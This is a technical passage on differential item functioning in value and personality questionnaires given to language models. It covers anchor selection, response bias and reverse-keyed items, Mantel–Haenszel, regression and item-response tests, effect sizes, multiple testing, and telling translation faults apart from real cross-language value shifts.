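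Purification repeats the test after removing the flagged items from the anchors. With a cut-off of one logit, the first round flags only item five. The second round compares the remaining items with each other and finds differences of no more than about 0.1, so the procedure stops.

The same procedure goes wrong when the translator has softened three of the five statements. In the first round, the two sound items come out at about −1.1 and the three softened ones at about +0.75. Only the sound items exceed the cut-off, so the analyst removes them and anchors on the softened ones. The next round changes nothing because the softened items are perfectly consistent with each other. Wallin and Huang point out that the anchors are not necessarily sound just because such a procedure settles.

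Anchoring on a few of the most stable items limits the damage from faulty ones, but a short anchor is imprecise. If each item's shift has a standard error of 0.4, four anchor items set the scale with a standard error of 0.2, and sixteen with a standard error of 0.1. An error in the anchor moves every other item by the same amount, so the items it causes to be falsely flagged all appear biased in the same direction.

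Regularisation estimates the DIF of all items at once and charges a price for it. The analyst minimises

−log-likelihood + λ Σ|δ|

where λ sets the price, and small effects shrink to exactly zero. Items with an effect of zero then act as anchors. Magis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2015 for questions with two answers. Schauberger and Mair (2020) are among those who extended it to several ordered answers, which most value questionnaires use.

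The penalty also distorts the effects it leaves non-zero. In a simplified version of the translation example, which treats the five rises as the data and fits them by least squares with λ = 0.5, only item five keeps a non-zero effect. But its estimate is 0.875 instead of 1.5, and the estimated impact is 0.425 instead of 0.3. Refitting without the penalty recovers 1.5 and 0.3, but the confidence intervals are still unreliable because the analyst used the same answers to choose the anchors and to estimate the effects. Penalising only differences in location can also leave differences in discrimination undetected, so an item with a zero location effect may still be biased.

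Alignment is meant for comparing many groups, such as four languages crossed with three framings. It does not require any item to work identically in every group, but looks for the group positions that leave the simplest pattern of item differences. Bayesian approximate invariance assumes instead that item shifts are normally distributed around zero. This penalises squared shifts, so with little other information it pulls the scale towards the mean, and a single extreme item can distort the scale.

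Some recent methods need no known anchors. Chen and colleagues (2023) choose the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects. When items discriminate equally, this sets the impact to the median of the item differences. They also provide confidence intervals that do not require selecting anchors first. Halpin (2024) treats DIF items as outliers when placing the groups on one scale. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, use the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics that is high when a few items account for most of the difference. In the translation example, the index is 0.73 with an impact of 0.3, 0.35 with an impact of 0.6, and 0.22 with an impact of 1.8, so it favours 0.3, as the median does.

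All of these methods would, or easily could, choose wrongly if the translator had softened most of the statements. The analyst should therefore apply at least two rules with different assumptions, such as the median and all other items, and look at the differences between pairs of items where the results disagree. If the items fall into two clusters 1.5 apart, the analyst cannot tell from the answers which cluster is sound, so someone who reads both languages has to compare the wording. The analyst also has to choose anchors separately for each comparison, because one developer's models may refuse an item that translates well.

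### Total scores as anchors

Many DIF tests use no explicit anchors and match models on their total score, so every item acts as an anchor. Leaving out the item under test gives the rest score. That item then can't influence its own matching score, but any other faulty items still can.

Rest scores also produce false DIF when the groups really differ on the trait. Suppose a rest score has a reliability of 0.7 within each family, meaning that 30% of its variance is noise, and the trait averages 0.8 higher in family B than in family A. Two models with the same rest score, one from each family, still differ in their expected trait by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. On an item without DIF and with discrimination a = 1.5, this creates about 0.36 logits of false DIF. A total that includes the item avoids the problem if all items have the same discrimination and none has DIF. Wallin and Huang explain that this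 is no longer guaranteed when discriminations differ, as they usually do.

### When the matching score measures response bias

Even a scale with good anchors may not measure a value. A questionnaire can contain forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where it indicates less. "Children should learn to respect authority" is forward-keyed, and "Children should question what adults tell them" could serve as its reverse. A model that values authority agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a model that tends towards the upper end of any scale agrees with both. If all the items are forward-keyed, the two models get similar scores.

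Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from this second kind of behaviour. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open-weight and ten proprietary, and treated each model as one respondent. The models answered 29 instruments, made up of the five scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about taking risks. In the main condition, the researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation and recorded the model's most probable answer. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who had answered the risk instruments.

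Their analysis rests on two averages for each model. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait in scale points, and r the response bias. Apart from noise,

average forward-keyed answer = θ + r

average reverse-keyed answer = 2m − θ + r

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and response bias moves them in the same direction. The averages therefore correlate negatively across respondents who differ mainly in the trait, and positively across respondents who differ mainly in response bias.

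The correlations on the five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. The share of variance due to response bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which comes to 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, and the share only to roughly 78–87%.

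These percentages apply only to the personality questionnaire, and they are shares, so a small trait variance raises them as much as a large bias does. Models in the study clustered near the middle of every trait. If developers all train for a similar assistant, models may differ little in personality, and a moderate bias would account for most of the remaining variation. But the bias was also larger in absolute terms for models than for people. Meyer and colleagues averaged its size over the instruments that contained both kinds of item, and got 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the bias was not a uniform tendency to agree.

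Among open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and bias was never stronger than −0.25 and never significant. Proprietary models did better, matching the human median on two traits and roughly doubling it on two others.

Internal consistency, the usual evidence that items measure one thing, was misleading. Across all 29 instruments, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items (r = −0.95 in models, −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, the standard reliability coefficient, reached 0.85 to 0.96 in models. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. An analyst who picked the most consistent items as anchors would therefore tend to pick items that share a response bias.

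The study did not test value questionnaires or look for DIF, and nobody has shown that its percentages hold for questions about authority or fairness. Trait differences may be larger there, because developers shape those answers deliberately. Meyer and colleagues think that sampling would not change the result substantially, but this is worth checking because Libovický found large differences between greedy decoding and sampling on survey questions. Meyer and colleagues' result held in all ten combinations of context, answer extraction and scale order that they tried, so the prompt format seems unlikely to explain it.

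### Balanced keying and a separate bias factor

Writing as many reversed items as forward ones protects the total score from response bias, but the bias can still distort the test of each item.

Suppose two families hold the same values, but family B has a response bias that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of agreeing with anything. A questionnaire has six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, and the analyst reverses the scores of the reverse-keyed ones so that a high score always means more of the trait. The bias then shifts family B by +0.8 on the forward items and −0.8 on the reversed ones. If the analyst uses the median shift to estimate the difference in values, they report a false difference of +0.8. They also flag all four reversed items, which could have revealed the bias, because each is at −1.6 relative to the median.

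With five of each, the average shift is zero and the families' scores correctly come out equal, even though every item is off by 0.8 in one direction or the other. The median shift could be anywhere between −0.8 and +0.8, so it can't provide a definite anchor.

A separate response-bias factor removes these item effects. For answers in their original direction, the model becomes

logit P(agree) = k a(θ − b) + r

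where k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reversed one, and r differs between language models. The analyst matches models on both θ and r before testing an item. In the example, r accounts for the whole 0.8 and no item shows DIF. This works only if the questionnaire has both kinds of item. If all items were forward-keyed and equally discriminating, the analyst could raise θ and lower r by a matching amount without changing any prediction.

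Meyer and colleagues use simpler averages to separate trait from bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones has an estimated trait of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both would look the same on the forward items alone, but its estimated trait is 3 and its bias is +1.

Forced choices, such as those in *GYROval*, need the same precaution against a preference for one position. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the response scale on every item did not remove the problem. They suggest reversing it on only half the items, which would take much less work than writing new statements, but they have not tested this.

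### Reversed items that models misread

Using a bias factor means assuming that the bias shifts answers to forward and reverse-keyed items by the same amount. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found models that violate this assumption. Their October 2026 study, a follow-up to *Plausible but Not Valid*, had models answer 68 items about work, 13 of them reverse-keyed, as 100 real Lithuanian employees. It compared 47 ordinary generative models with 14 "decision models", a new kind that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead of text.

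People distinguished forward items from reversed ones more sharply than any of the models did. The average answer to forward items exceeded the average answer to reversed items by 2.00 in people and by 1.20 in the median generative model. A general tendency to agree explains little of this difference, since the median generative model agreed only 0.21 human standard deviations more than people overall. Generative models typically agreed less than people with forward items and more with reversed ones, which could also result from staying close to the middle of the scale. The median model chose the midpoint in 38% of its answers, compared with 21% for people.

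Several decision models seem to have misread the reversed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 answered forward items slightly lower than people did, but its average for reversed items was 6.2 human standard deviations above theirs. On the statement "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 and the model 3.86. By contrast, Solar Decide Flash agreed with both kinds of item over three standard deviations more than people did, which looks like a general response bias.

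Misreading reversed statements and a habit of agreeing can produce the same average scores. A model that scores 4 on both forward and reversed items may have a neutral trait of 3 and a habit of agreeing, or a trait of 4 and a failure to notice the reversals. An analyst who uses the bias factor will always attribute these scores to agreement. If one family misreads reversed statements more often than another, the analyst will therefore underestimate its trait and record the misreading as response bias.

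Reversed items without a negation, such as "I keep my cool" as the reverse of "I worry about things", help to tell these apart. When Meyer and colleagues restricted their analysis to such items, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08, so negation does not explain their result. The Lithuanian study used a different language and different questions, and its models answered as employees with given profiles instead of giving their own default answers. Any of these may account for the difference. A value questionnaire needs its own check in every language, preferably using reversed statements both with and without negation.

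Analysts can make the same mistake as the models. In the first version of the original audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reversed the human answers to the 13 items but not the models' answers. Correcting this and another scoring error changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion. In a DIF study, a similar error in one group's data could cause every reversed item to be flagged. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking the direction of scoring with one item whose answer is known, such as the statement about new ideas.

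### Centring each model's scores

Researchers who study human values often subtract each respondent's average answer from all of that respondent's answers. This centring is easy to apply to language models and needs no statistical model of the bias. But it can remove real differences or create DIF in sound items, depending on how the items are keyed and when the analyst centres the answers.

If half of the items for a trait are reverse-worded and their answers have not yet been rescored, the trait cancels out of a model's average answer. Only the response bias remains, so centring the answers by subtracting this average is correct. If the analyst rescores the reversed items first, the bias cancels instead and the average contains the trait. Centring then removes the difference in values that the questionnaire was supposed to measure and leaves the bias in place.

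Centring creates false DIF when keying is unbalanced. Suppose family B is truly one point higher on authority, neither family has a response bias, and eight of ten items are forward-keyed. Before reverse-scoring, B's answers are one point higher on eight items and one point lower on two, so its average is 0.6 higher. After centring, the difference is +0.4 on the forward items and −1.6 on the reversed ones. Reverse-scoring those two items changes their difference to +1.6, compared with +0.4 for the rest. Anchoring on the median then flags both items at +1.2, although all ten work the same way in both families.

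Centring across several traits has a similar effect. If 20 of 60 items concern authority and family B is 0.6 higher on all of them in the original direction, B's overall average rises by 0.2. Centring then reduces the authority difference to 0.4 and makes B look 0.2 lower on the other 40 items, where the families do not differ.

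## Testing each item and measuring the size of the difference

Once the models have matching scores, the analyst can test each item for DIF. Four kinds of test are in common use.

| Procedure | Data it suits | Same models in two languages | Non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | One yes-or-no answer per model, two groups | Only if each model is its own stratum | Often misses it |
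| Logistic or ordinal regression | Yes-or-no or graded answers | Yes, with standard errors clustered by model | Yes |
| Likelihood-ratio or Wald test of item parameters | Yes-or-no or graded answers from a large panel | Yes, if one fit covers both languages | Yes |
| Hierarchical model | Answers across many families, languages and framings | Yes | Yes, if slopes can vary |

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

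Mantel and Haenszel introduced their test in biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer later applied it to DIF. The analyst sorts the models into strata by matching score, compares the two groups within each stratum and pools the results. In a given stratum, let A be the number of models in the first group that endorse the item and B the number that do not. C and D are the same counts for the second group, and N is the total. The common odds ratio is

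α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Suppose two groups of 60 models answer the authority item, and each group has 20 models in each of the low, middle and high strata.

| Stratum | First group: endorse / do not | Second group: endorse / do not | A × D | B × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 / 14 | 3 / 17 | 102 | 42 |
| Middle | 10 / 10 | 6 / 14 | 140 | 60 |
| High | 15 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 135 | 55 |
| Sum | | | 377 | 157 |

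N is 40 in every stratum and cancels, so α is 377/157, or 2.40. Among models at about the same trait level, the odds of endorsement are 2.4 times as high in the first group as in the second. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of α, here 0.88, by −2.35 to get a measure called delta, which is −2.06 for this item. The negative sign means the item is easier for the first group to endorse.

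The variance of log α is

Σ (AD + αBC)(A + D + α(B + C)) / N², divided by 2 × (Σ AD/N)²

which gives a standard error of 0.41. The log ratio is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03).

ETS sorts items into three classes, and *Finding Words Associated with DIF* sets out the rule. An item is in class A, negligible, if delta is smaller than 1 in size or does not differ significantly from zero. It is in class C, large, if delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in class B. Delta's standard error is 2.35 × 0.41, or 0.96, so a delta of 2.06 is 1.1 standard errors beyond 1. That difference is not significant, so the item is in class B even though its delta is above 1.5.

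Even the item's class B rating is doubtful. The traditional version of the test, which Cichrová and colleagues describe, subtracts 0.5 from the difference between observed and expected endorsements to allow for small counts. This version gives a chi-squared value of 3.80 (p = 0.051), just below the threshold of 3.84, which would put the item in class A.

Both calculations assume 120 independent models. If the models instead come in clusters of four, such as fine-tunes of one base model, and answers within a cluster correlate at 0.6, the design effect is 2.8 and the standard error rises by a factor of √2.8 to 0.68. The log ratio is then 1.3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.20), so the evidence for DIF is no longer statistically significant.

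Three strata are also coarse, so if the groups differ on the trait, they still differ a little within each stratum, and some of that difference ends up in the odds ratio. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* used ten strata, but its comparison of girls and boys had over 1,300 pupils of each sex per item on average. With 60 models per group, ten strata would leave about six models per group in each stratum.

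The test looks for a shift in one direction, so it can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. In the earlier example, the authority item had a discrimination of 1.5 in one group and 0.5 in the other. With equal numbers of models at trait levels of −1, 0 and +1, the odds ratio is 0.37 at −1 and 2.7 at +1. These cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

When each model answers an item in both English and Chinese, the analyst can treat each model as its own stratum. The Mantel–Haenszel test then becomes McNemar's test, which uses only the models that change their answer. If 12 of 40 models endorse the item only in Chinese and 4 only in English, the odds ratio is 12/4, or 3. However, matching on the model doesn't control for changes in its values, which may shift when it answers in Chinese. If the anchor items have an odds ratio of 2, only the remaining factor of 1.5 suggests DIF, provided that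 the items discriminate equally well.

A small panel of models also limits this test. If all nine models that Shao and colleagues tested changed their answer to an item in the same direction, the two-sided p-value would be 2/2⁹, or 0.0039. With their 157 items, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag nothing unless at least 13 items reached that value.

### Logistic and ordinal regression

Logistic regression keeps the matching score continuous instead of cutting it into strata. With G marking the group as before, the full regression is

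logit P(endorse) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

The analyst fits a logistic regression in three steps, first with the score alone, then adding the group term, and finally adding the product of score and group. A better fit at the second step indicates uniform DIF, and a better fit at the third indicates non-uniform DIF. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and at the 5% level it must exceed 3.84 for one added term or 5.99 for both together.

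In the earlier example of uniform DIF, β₂ is 1.2 and β₃ is 0. In the non-uniform example, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −1, so this regression can detect the difference that the Mantel–Haenszel test misses. When β₃ is not zero, β₂ describes the gap between the groups only at θ = 0, so the analyst should plot the two curves before saying which group finds the item easier to endorse.

For a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, ordinal regression replaces the probability of endorsement with the probability of choosing option k or higher:

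logit P(answer ≥ k) = β₀ₖ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

The regression gives each boundary between options its own intercept but uses a single β₂, so it assumes that DIF moves every boundary by the same amount. If only the top boundary of a five-point scale has moved, the estimate averages that shift with three shifts of zero. Letting β₂ differ between boundaries reveals this, but a small panel may not support the extra parameters.

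Regression can also use the number of runs in which a model endorses the item, such as four out of five. When each model is tested in both languages, it contributes two matching scores and two sets of answers, so the standard errors must be clustered by model.

Small panels can produce extremely large estimates. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students a test written by GPT-4o and checked 17 of its questions for uniform DIF. For one question they report a group difference of 76.61 in log-odds (p = 0.0041), which would be an odds ratio above 10³³. This is probably a case of separation, where the regression can predict the answers perfectly or nearly so, and a larger coefficient always improves the fit. The groups were also poorly chosen, because the researchers split the students at the median of their estimated ability and then matched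 them on that same estimate, so the group label added no information beyond the matching score.

Panels of language models are prone to separation because every model in a family may give the same answer. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models using a regression with a ridge penalty, which pulls large coefficients towards zero. It flagged 17 items, compared with 13 for the Mantel–Haenszel test.

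### Likelihood-ratio and Wald tests of item parameters

The first two procedures take the matching score as given, but a two-group item response model estimates the trait and the item parameters together. The anchor items have the same parameters in both groups, while the parameters of the other items may differ between groups.

To run a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the model once with the tested item's location and discrimination equal across groups, and again with both free. If the item has no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A graded item with five options has one discrimination and four boundary locations, so its test has five degrees of freedom. To test for non-uniform DIF, the analyst frees only the discrimination.

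A Wald test needs only the fit with free parameters. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the standard error of that difference. If the location is 0 in one group and −0.8 in the other, and the standard error is 0.35, the result is −2.3 and the test flags the item. Wald tests are quicker when there are many items, but they depend on accurate standard errors, and those from small panels are often inaccurate.

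Dhar and colleagues used a test of this type on translated benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. They estimated item difficulties separately in each language and chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the tested items in mathematics and 31.8% of those in general knowledge showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on general knowledge, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on mathematics, at 63%.

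These percentages leave out the anchors, which are the most stable items. If all the anchors are sound, the percentages for the full benchmarks are about 36% and 24%. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by 38 points for flagged items.

The same models answered in every language, but fitting each language separately gives no estimate of the correlation between errors in two languages. Ignoring a positive correlation makes the standard error of a shift too large. The roughly 100 models came from a public leaderboard and probably included closely related models, which makes the standard error too small. It is unclear which effect is stronger. An alternative is to fit both languages at once, with two correlated traits for each model.

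Dhar and colleagues did not test discrimination, because it varied so much across languages that they could not find stable anchors for it. Their results therefore do not cover non-uniform DIF. Stewart and colleagues decided against a two-group item response model, because nobody has established that its estimates are reliable with groups as small as 21 and 11 models.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, analyses all items and families together. A simple version is

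logit P(endorse) = φ_f + θ_m − b_i + δ_if

where φ_f is the average trait level of family f, θ_m is model m's position within its family, b_i is the item's location and δ_if is the DIF of item i for that family. The effects δ_if come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which the analyst estimates from the data. The zero mean is an assumption about anchoring. If most items share a bias, φ_f will absorb it.

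For paired languages, the analyst adds three terms to each Chinese answer: the average rise across all models and items, the model's departure from that average, and the item's departure from it, which is the only term that represents DIF. To allow for non-uniform DIF, the analyst also lets an item's discrimination vary by model family.

The model pulls noisy estimates towards zero. It multiplies each item's raw effect by τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the effect's standard error. For a raw effect of 0.88 with s = 0.68, the factor is 0.16 when τ = 0.3, which reduces the estimate to 0.14. When τ = 1, the estimate falls only to 0.60. If the data contain few families or items, τ itself is uncertain, so the analyst should report results for several plausible values. Bayesian estimation automatically averages over these values.

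Zheng and Yang fitted a closely related model to five benchmarks, each with at least 1,800 models from five families. They replaced the single trait with up to 128 dimensions of ability to avoid mistaking ordinary differences in skill for DIF. They fixed the penalty on the family effects in advance, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. They measured DIF as the gap between the highest and lowest of the five family effects. This gap is never negative, so noise alone makes it larger. If an item has no DIF and each family effect has a standard error of 0.2, the expected gap is about 0.47.

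All of these procedures require the analyst to choose groups beforehand. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an alternative, the latent space item response model, which places language models and items on a common map. The log-odds of a correct answer depend on the model's overall level, the item's easiness and the distance between the two on the map. Models that do unexpectedly well on the same items therefore end up near those items. An analyst could then check whether the clusters on the map match developers or languages. The paper's benchmarks have right answers, so applying the method to value questions is still only a suggestion.

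### Effect sizes and their cut-offs

With enough models, even trivial DIF becomes statistically significant, so the analyst also needs to measure its size. Most of these procedures naturally measure it in log-odds, which are hard to interpret because the same difference can correspond to different changes in the endorsement rate. For example, a log odds ratio of 0.88 raises a rate of 50% to 71%, but a rate of 5% only to 11%.

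The change in expected item score is easier to understand. In the worked example, the second group's endorsement rates are 15, 20 and 20 percentage points lower in the three strata, or 18 points on average. For a graded item, the analyst averages the differences in mean answers in the same way and divides by the standard deviation of the answers. A matched difference of 0.3 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 gives an effect of 0.3.

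Another common measure is the change in R², which is how much better the regression predicts the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it includes group membership. Except where noted, the revised cut-offs in the table apply to uniform DIF and come from Cichrová and colleagues, who simulated 1,008 conditions 1,000 times each.

| Measure | Usual cut-offs for moderate and large DIF | Origin | Revised cut-offs |
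|---|---|---|---|
| ETS delta | 1 and 1.5 | ETS practice in the 1980s | Unchanged |
| Change in endorsement rate | 0.05 and 0.10 | Older testing convention | 0.084 and 0.116 |
| Change in R² | 0.13 and 0.26 | Cohen's general guidelines for correlations | 0.010 and 0.021 |
| Change in R² | 0.035 and 0.07 | A simulation linked indirectly to delta | 0.010 and 0.021 |
| Standardised mean difference, graded items | 0.17 and 0.25 | Testing convention | Not studied |

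The older cut-offs for delta and R² can contradict each other. Cichrová and colleagues tested whether 11- and 15-year-olds with similar overall health complaints were equally likely to report trouble sleeping. At the average level of complaints, the estimated rates were 70% and 83%. Delta was 1.66, which is large, but the change in R² was 0.015, which is negligible by either of the older standards. In the simulations, the R² cut-offs of 0.035 and 0.07 classified only 27% of items with uniform DIF correctly, and the revised cut-offs raised this to 63%.

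The revised cut-offs agree better with each other because the researchers tied them all to delta. The delta cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 are conventions from educational testing, so we cannot use them to judge how much bias matters when comparing language models' values.

The simulations also used yes-or-no items with discriminations close to 1 and a normally distributed trait. Language models may be much more consistent than people, particularly at a temperature of 0, which can give items very high discriminations. Delta reaches 1.5 with a location shift of 1.28 when an item's discrimination is 0.5, but with a shift of only 0.11 when it is 6.

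A more useful measure is how far an item's bias moves the comparison that the study will report. In a ten-item authority scale, an item with an 18-point bias changes the average endorsement rate by 1.8 points. That would hardly matter if two model families differed by 30 points, but it would account for most of a 2-point difference.

In non-uniform DIF, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the analyst can instead average the absolute gap between the two curves, giving more weight to trait levels where more models lie. If the trait is normally distributed, this average is about 14 points for the non-uniform version of the authority item. Cichrová and colleagues recommend the measure only for samples of at least 1,000, and most panels of language models are far smaller.

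### Testing many items

If none of 60 items has DIF, testing them all at the 5% level still produces three false flags on average, and the chance of at least one is 95% if the tests are independent. Stewart and colleagues tested 398 items, which would produce about 20 false flags if none had DIF. They flagged 94 at this level when they used the Mantel–Haenszel test to compare OpenAI and Anthropic models.

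To get a stricter cut-off, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers without DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each set. They set the cut-off so that only 5% of the simulated sets had any item above it, and 13 of the real items exceeded it. The same procedure reduced the number of items flagged between closed and open models from 41 to none. However, the simulations treated models as independent once their refusal ability was known, and the researchers acknowledge that similarities among models from the same developer may have inflated the differences they found.

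Controlling the chance of even one false flag makes the test miss more biased items. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dhar and colleagues used, is more lenient because it controls only the false-discovery rate, the share of flags that are false.

The acceptable false-discovery rate depends on what happens to a flagged item. If someone will reread the translation, a false flag wastes a few minutes, and the analyst could accept a rate of 10% or 20%. If the item will be deleted or reported as evidence of a developer's bias, 5% is safer. The correction for multiple testing must cover every comparison the analyst makes. Eight model families form 28 pairs, so testing 60 items for every pair takes 1,680 tests.

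### Power and equivalence

Small panels miss most moderate DIF. In the worked example, with 60 independent models per group, the chance of detecting a true log ratio of 0.88 is about 57%. That chance falls to 18% for a delta of 1, the lower limit for moderate DIF. An 80% chance of detecting a delta of 1 would require about 430 models per group, or about 1,200 if the models are clustered as described earlier. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* likewise says that DIF analysis needs hundreds of respondents per group, if not thousands.

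Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With a standard error of 0.41, an item is significant only if its log ratio is at least 0.80, a delta of 1.88, so every flagged item looks large whatever its true DIF. When Cichrová and colleagues simulated samples of up to 200, about 5% of the items without DIF were flagged, and four fifths of those appeared to have large DIF. With samples of 10,000, all the falsely flagged items appeared to have negligible DIF. An analyst with a small panel should therefore expect a flagged item's effect to shrink when new models answer it.

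Non-uniform DIF is even harder to detect. In Cichrová and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF across all sample sizes.

A non-significant DIF test does not show that an item is fair. Equivalence testing requires the analyst to show that any DIF is smaller than a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is a delta of 1 in either direction, which is a log odds ratio of 0.43. The analyst runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a log odds ratio of 0.43 or more and one to reject −0.43 or less. Both tests reject at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.43 and 0.43.

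With a standard error of 0.41, the 90% interval extends 0.67 either side of the estimate, so no item in the worked panel could pass, even with an estimate of zero. An item with an estimate of zero would pass with about 150 independent models per group. But random error usually moves the estimate away from zero even when there is no DIF, so an item without DIF needs about 470 independent models per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

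The two tests together can leave an item in any of four positions.

| Estimate and 90% interval, log-odds | Differs from zero at the 5% level? | Within ±0.43? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (0.60 to 1.20) | Yes | No | DIF |
| 0.05 (−0.20 to 0.30) | No | Yes | Equivalent |
| 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) | Yes | Yes | DIF, but too small to matter |
| 0.30 (−0.37 to 0.97) | No | No | Undecided |

In a panel of a few dozen models, most items will be undecided. They can stay in the questionnaire, but the analyst should not describe them as free of DIF or use them as anchors based on the test alone. For non-uniform DIF, the margin should apply to the whole curve, for example by requiring a gap of less than 10 percentage points at every trait level where the panel has models.

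The analyst has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any item will pass if the margin is wide enough. A Bayesian analyst can instead report the probability that DIF lies within the margin, but this probability can depend more on the prior than on the answers. In the clustered version of the worked example, with τ fixed at 0.3, the hierarchical model gives an 83% probability that the item's log ratio is within ±0.43, compared with 84% before any model had answered.

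## Comparing languages: a translation fault or a different value

An ordinary DIF test compares one Spanish version of an item with one English version, so the language and the translation always change together. If models answer the two versions differently, the difference has three likely sources. The translator may have made a mistake in that sentence, the item may depend on a concept with no close Spanish equivalent, or the models may express different values in Spanish. In the last case, the shift is impact and the item is sound. Anchor items become unreliable when translation affects most of the questionnaire, but writing more versions of each item gives evidence that does not depend on the anchors.

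### What each source predicts

Suppose the Spanish version of "Children should learn to respect authority" translates "authority" with a word that suggests experts. Most models' answers to this item should shift in the same direction, because they all receive the same wrong word. Their answers to the other items should not shift, and a second translator is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

A word with no exact equivalent in the other language can bias every item that uses it. Spanish translators of English "fairness", for example, have to choose between words closer to "justice" and "equity". An item that describes fairness without naming it, such as one about dividing a prize equally, avoids this risk. A second translation may repeat the shift or change its size, depending on the word it uses. A better test is to describe the concept in both languages instead of naming it, because if the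 shift disappears, the word was the cause.

If models really favour authority more in Spanish, their agreement should rise on every forward-keyed authority item and fall on every reversed one, whoever translates them. The shift may appear in only some models, because developers train them differently.

| Source of the shift | Other items | New translations | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty translation | Do not move | The shift disappears | Most move the same way on this item |
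| No close equivalent | Only items that name the concept move | The shift remains or depends on the word chosen | Most move in similar ways |
| Different expressed values | All items for the trait move, reversed ones in the opposite direction | The shift remains | Some may not move |

These predictions can fail. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they could all share a real difference in values. A small translation fault may also change the answer of a model that is close to switching between two answers, without changing the other models' answers.

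Retranslating the statements also does not reveal faults in the answer labels, such as a milder Spanish phrase for "agree". A higher refusal rate in one language can distort the averages too.

### Several versions in each language

For each item, at least three translators should work separately from the same English original, and the researcher should write at least three English paraphrases. The paraphrases show how far the score moves when only the wording changes. If equivalent wordings have a standard deviation of σ, and there are k versions in each language, the standard error of the difference between languages is

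σ × √(2/k)

With σ = 0.3 on a five-point item, the standard error is 0.42 for one version per language and 0.24 for three. A shift of 0.8 would be 1.9 standard errors with one version and 3.3 with three. Adding models or runs cannot reduce this error, because they all use the same sentences. Two machine translation systems may also make the same mistake, so their versions are not fully independent.

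In back-translation, a translator who has not seen the original turns the Spanish sentence back into English. Researchers usually compare the result with the original by eye, but they can also test it on the models. If the back-translation is "Children should learn to respect experts", and it scores as high in English as the Spanish version does in Spanish, the change in meaning probably explains the shift.

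Back-translation can also hide a mistake. A translator might render "eventually" as "eventualmente", which means "possibly" in Spanish, and a second translator, misled by the same resemblance, might translate it back as "eventually". Bilingual reviewers can catch this, along with changes in tone. They should read every item before seeing any results, since someone who knows that an item shifted will usually find something wrong with it.

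### A worked example

Three English paraphrases of a five-point item, scored from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), might average 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3 across all models.

Suppose three Spanish versions score 3.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The last two fall within the English range, so the first is probably a bad translation. A researcher who had only that version would have reported a shift of 0.8. Averaging all three gives a shift of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.29, which looks like no effect and leaves the bad translation in the questionnaire. Checking each version separately and sending the odd one to the reviewers is better than averaging.

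Now suppose the Spanish versions score 3.1, 3.0 and 3.2. The average shift is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.08, so the small differences between wordings within each language cannot explain it. The evidence is weaker than a shift of ten standard errors would usually be, because with only three versions in each language a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

The shift goes beyond wording but does not yet show that the models express different values. The researcher still has to look at the other items for the same trait, each averaged over its own translations.

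| Other authority items in Spanish | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Forward items rise by about 0.8 and reversed items fall by about 0.8 | Different expressed values |
| Only items that name "authority" rise | No close equivalent for the concept |
| No other item moves | Something particular to this item, such as its reference to children |
| Forward and reversed items both rise | A response bias in Spanish |

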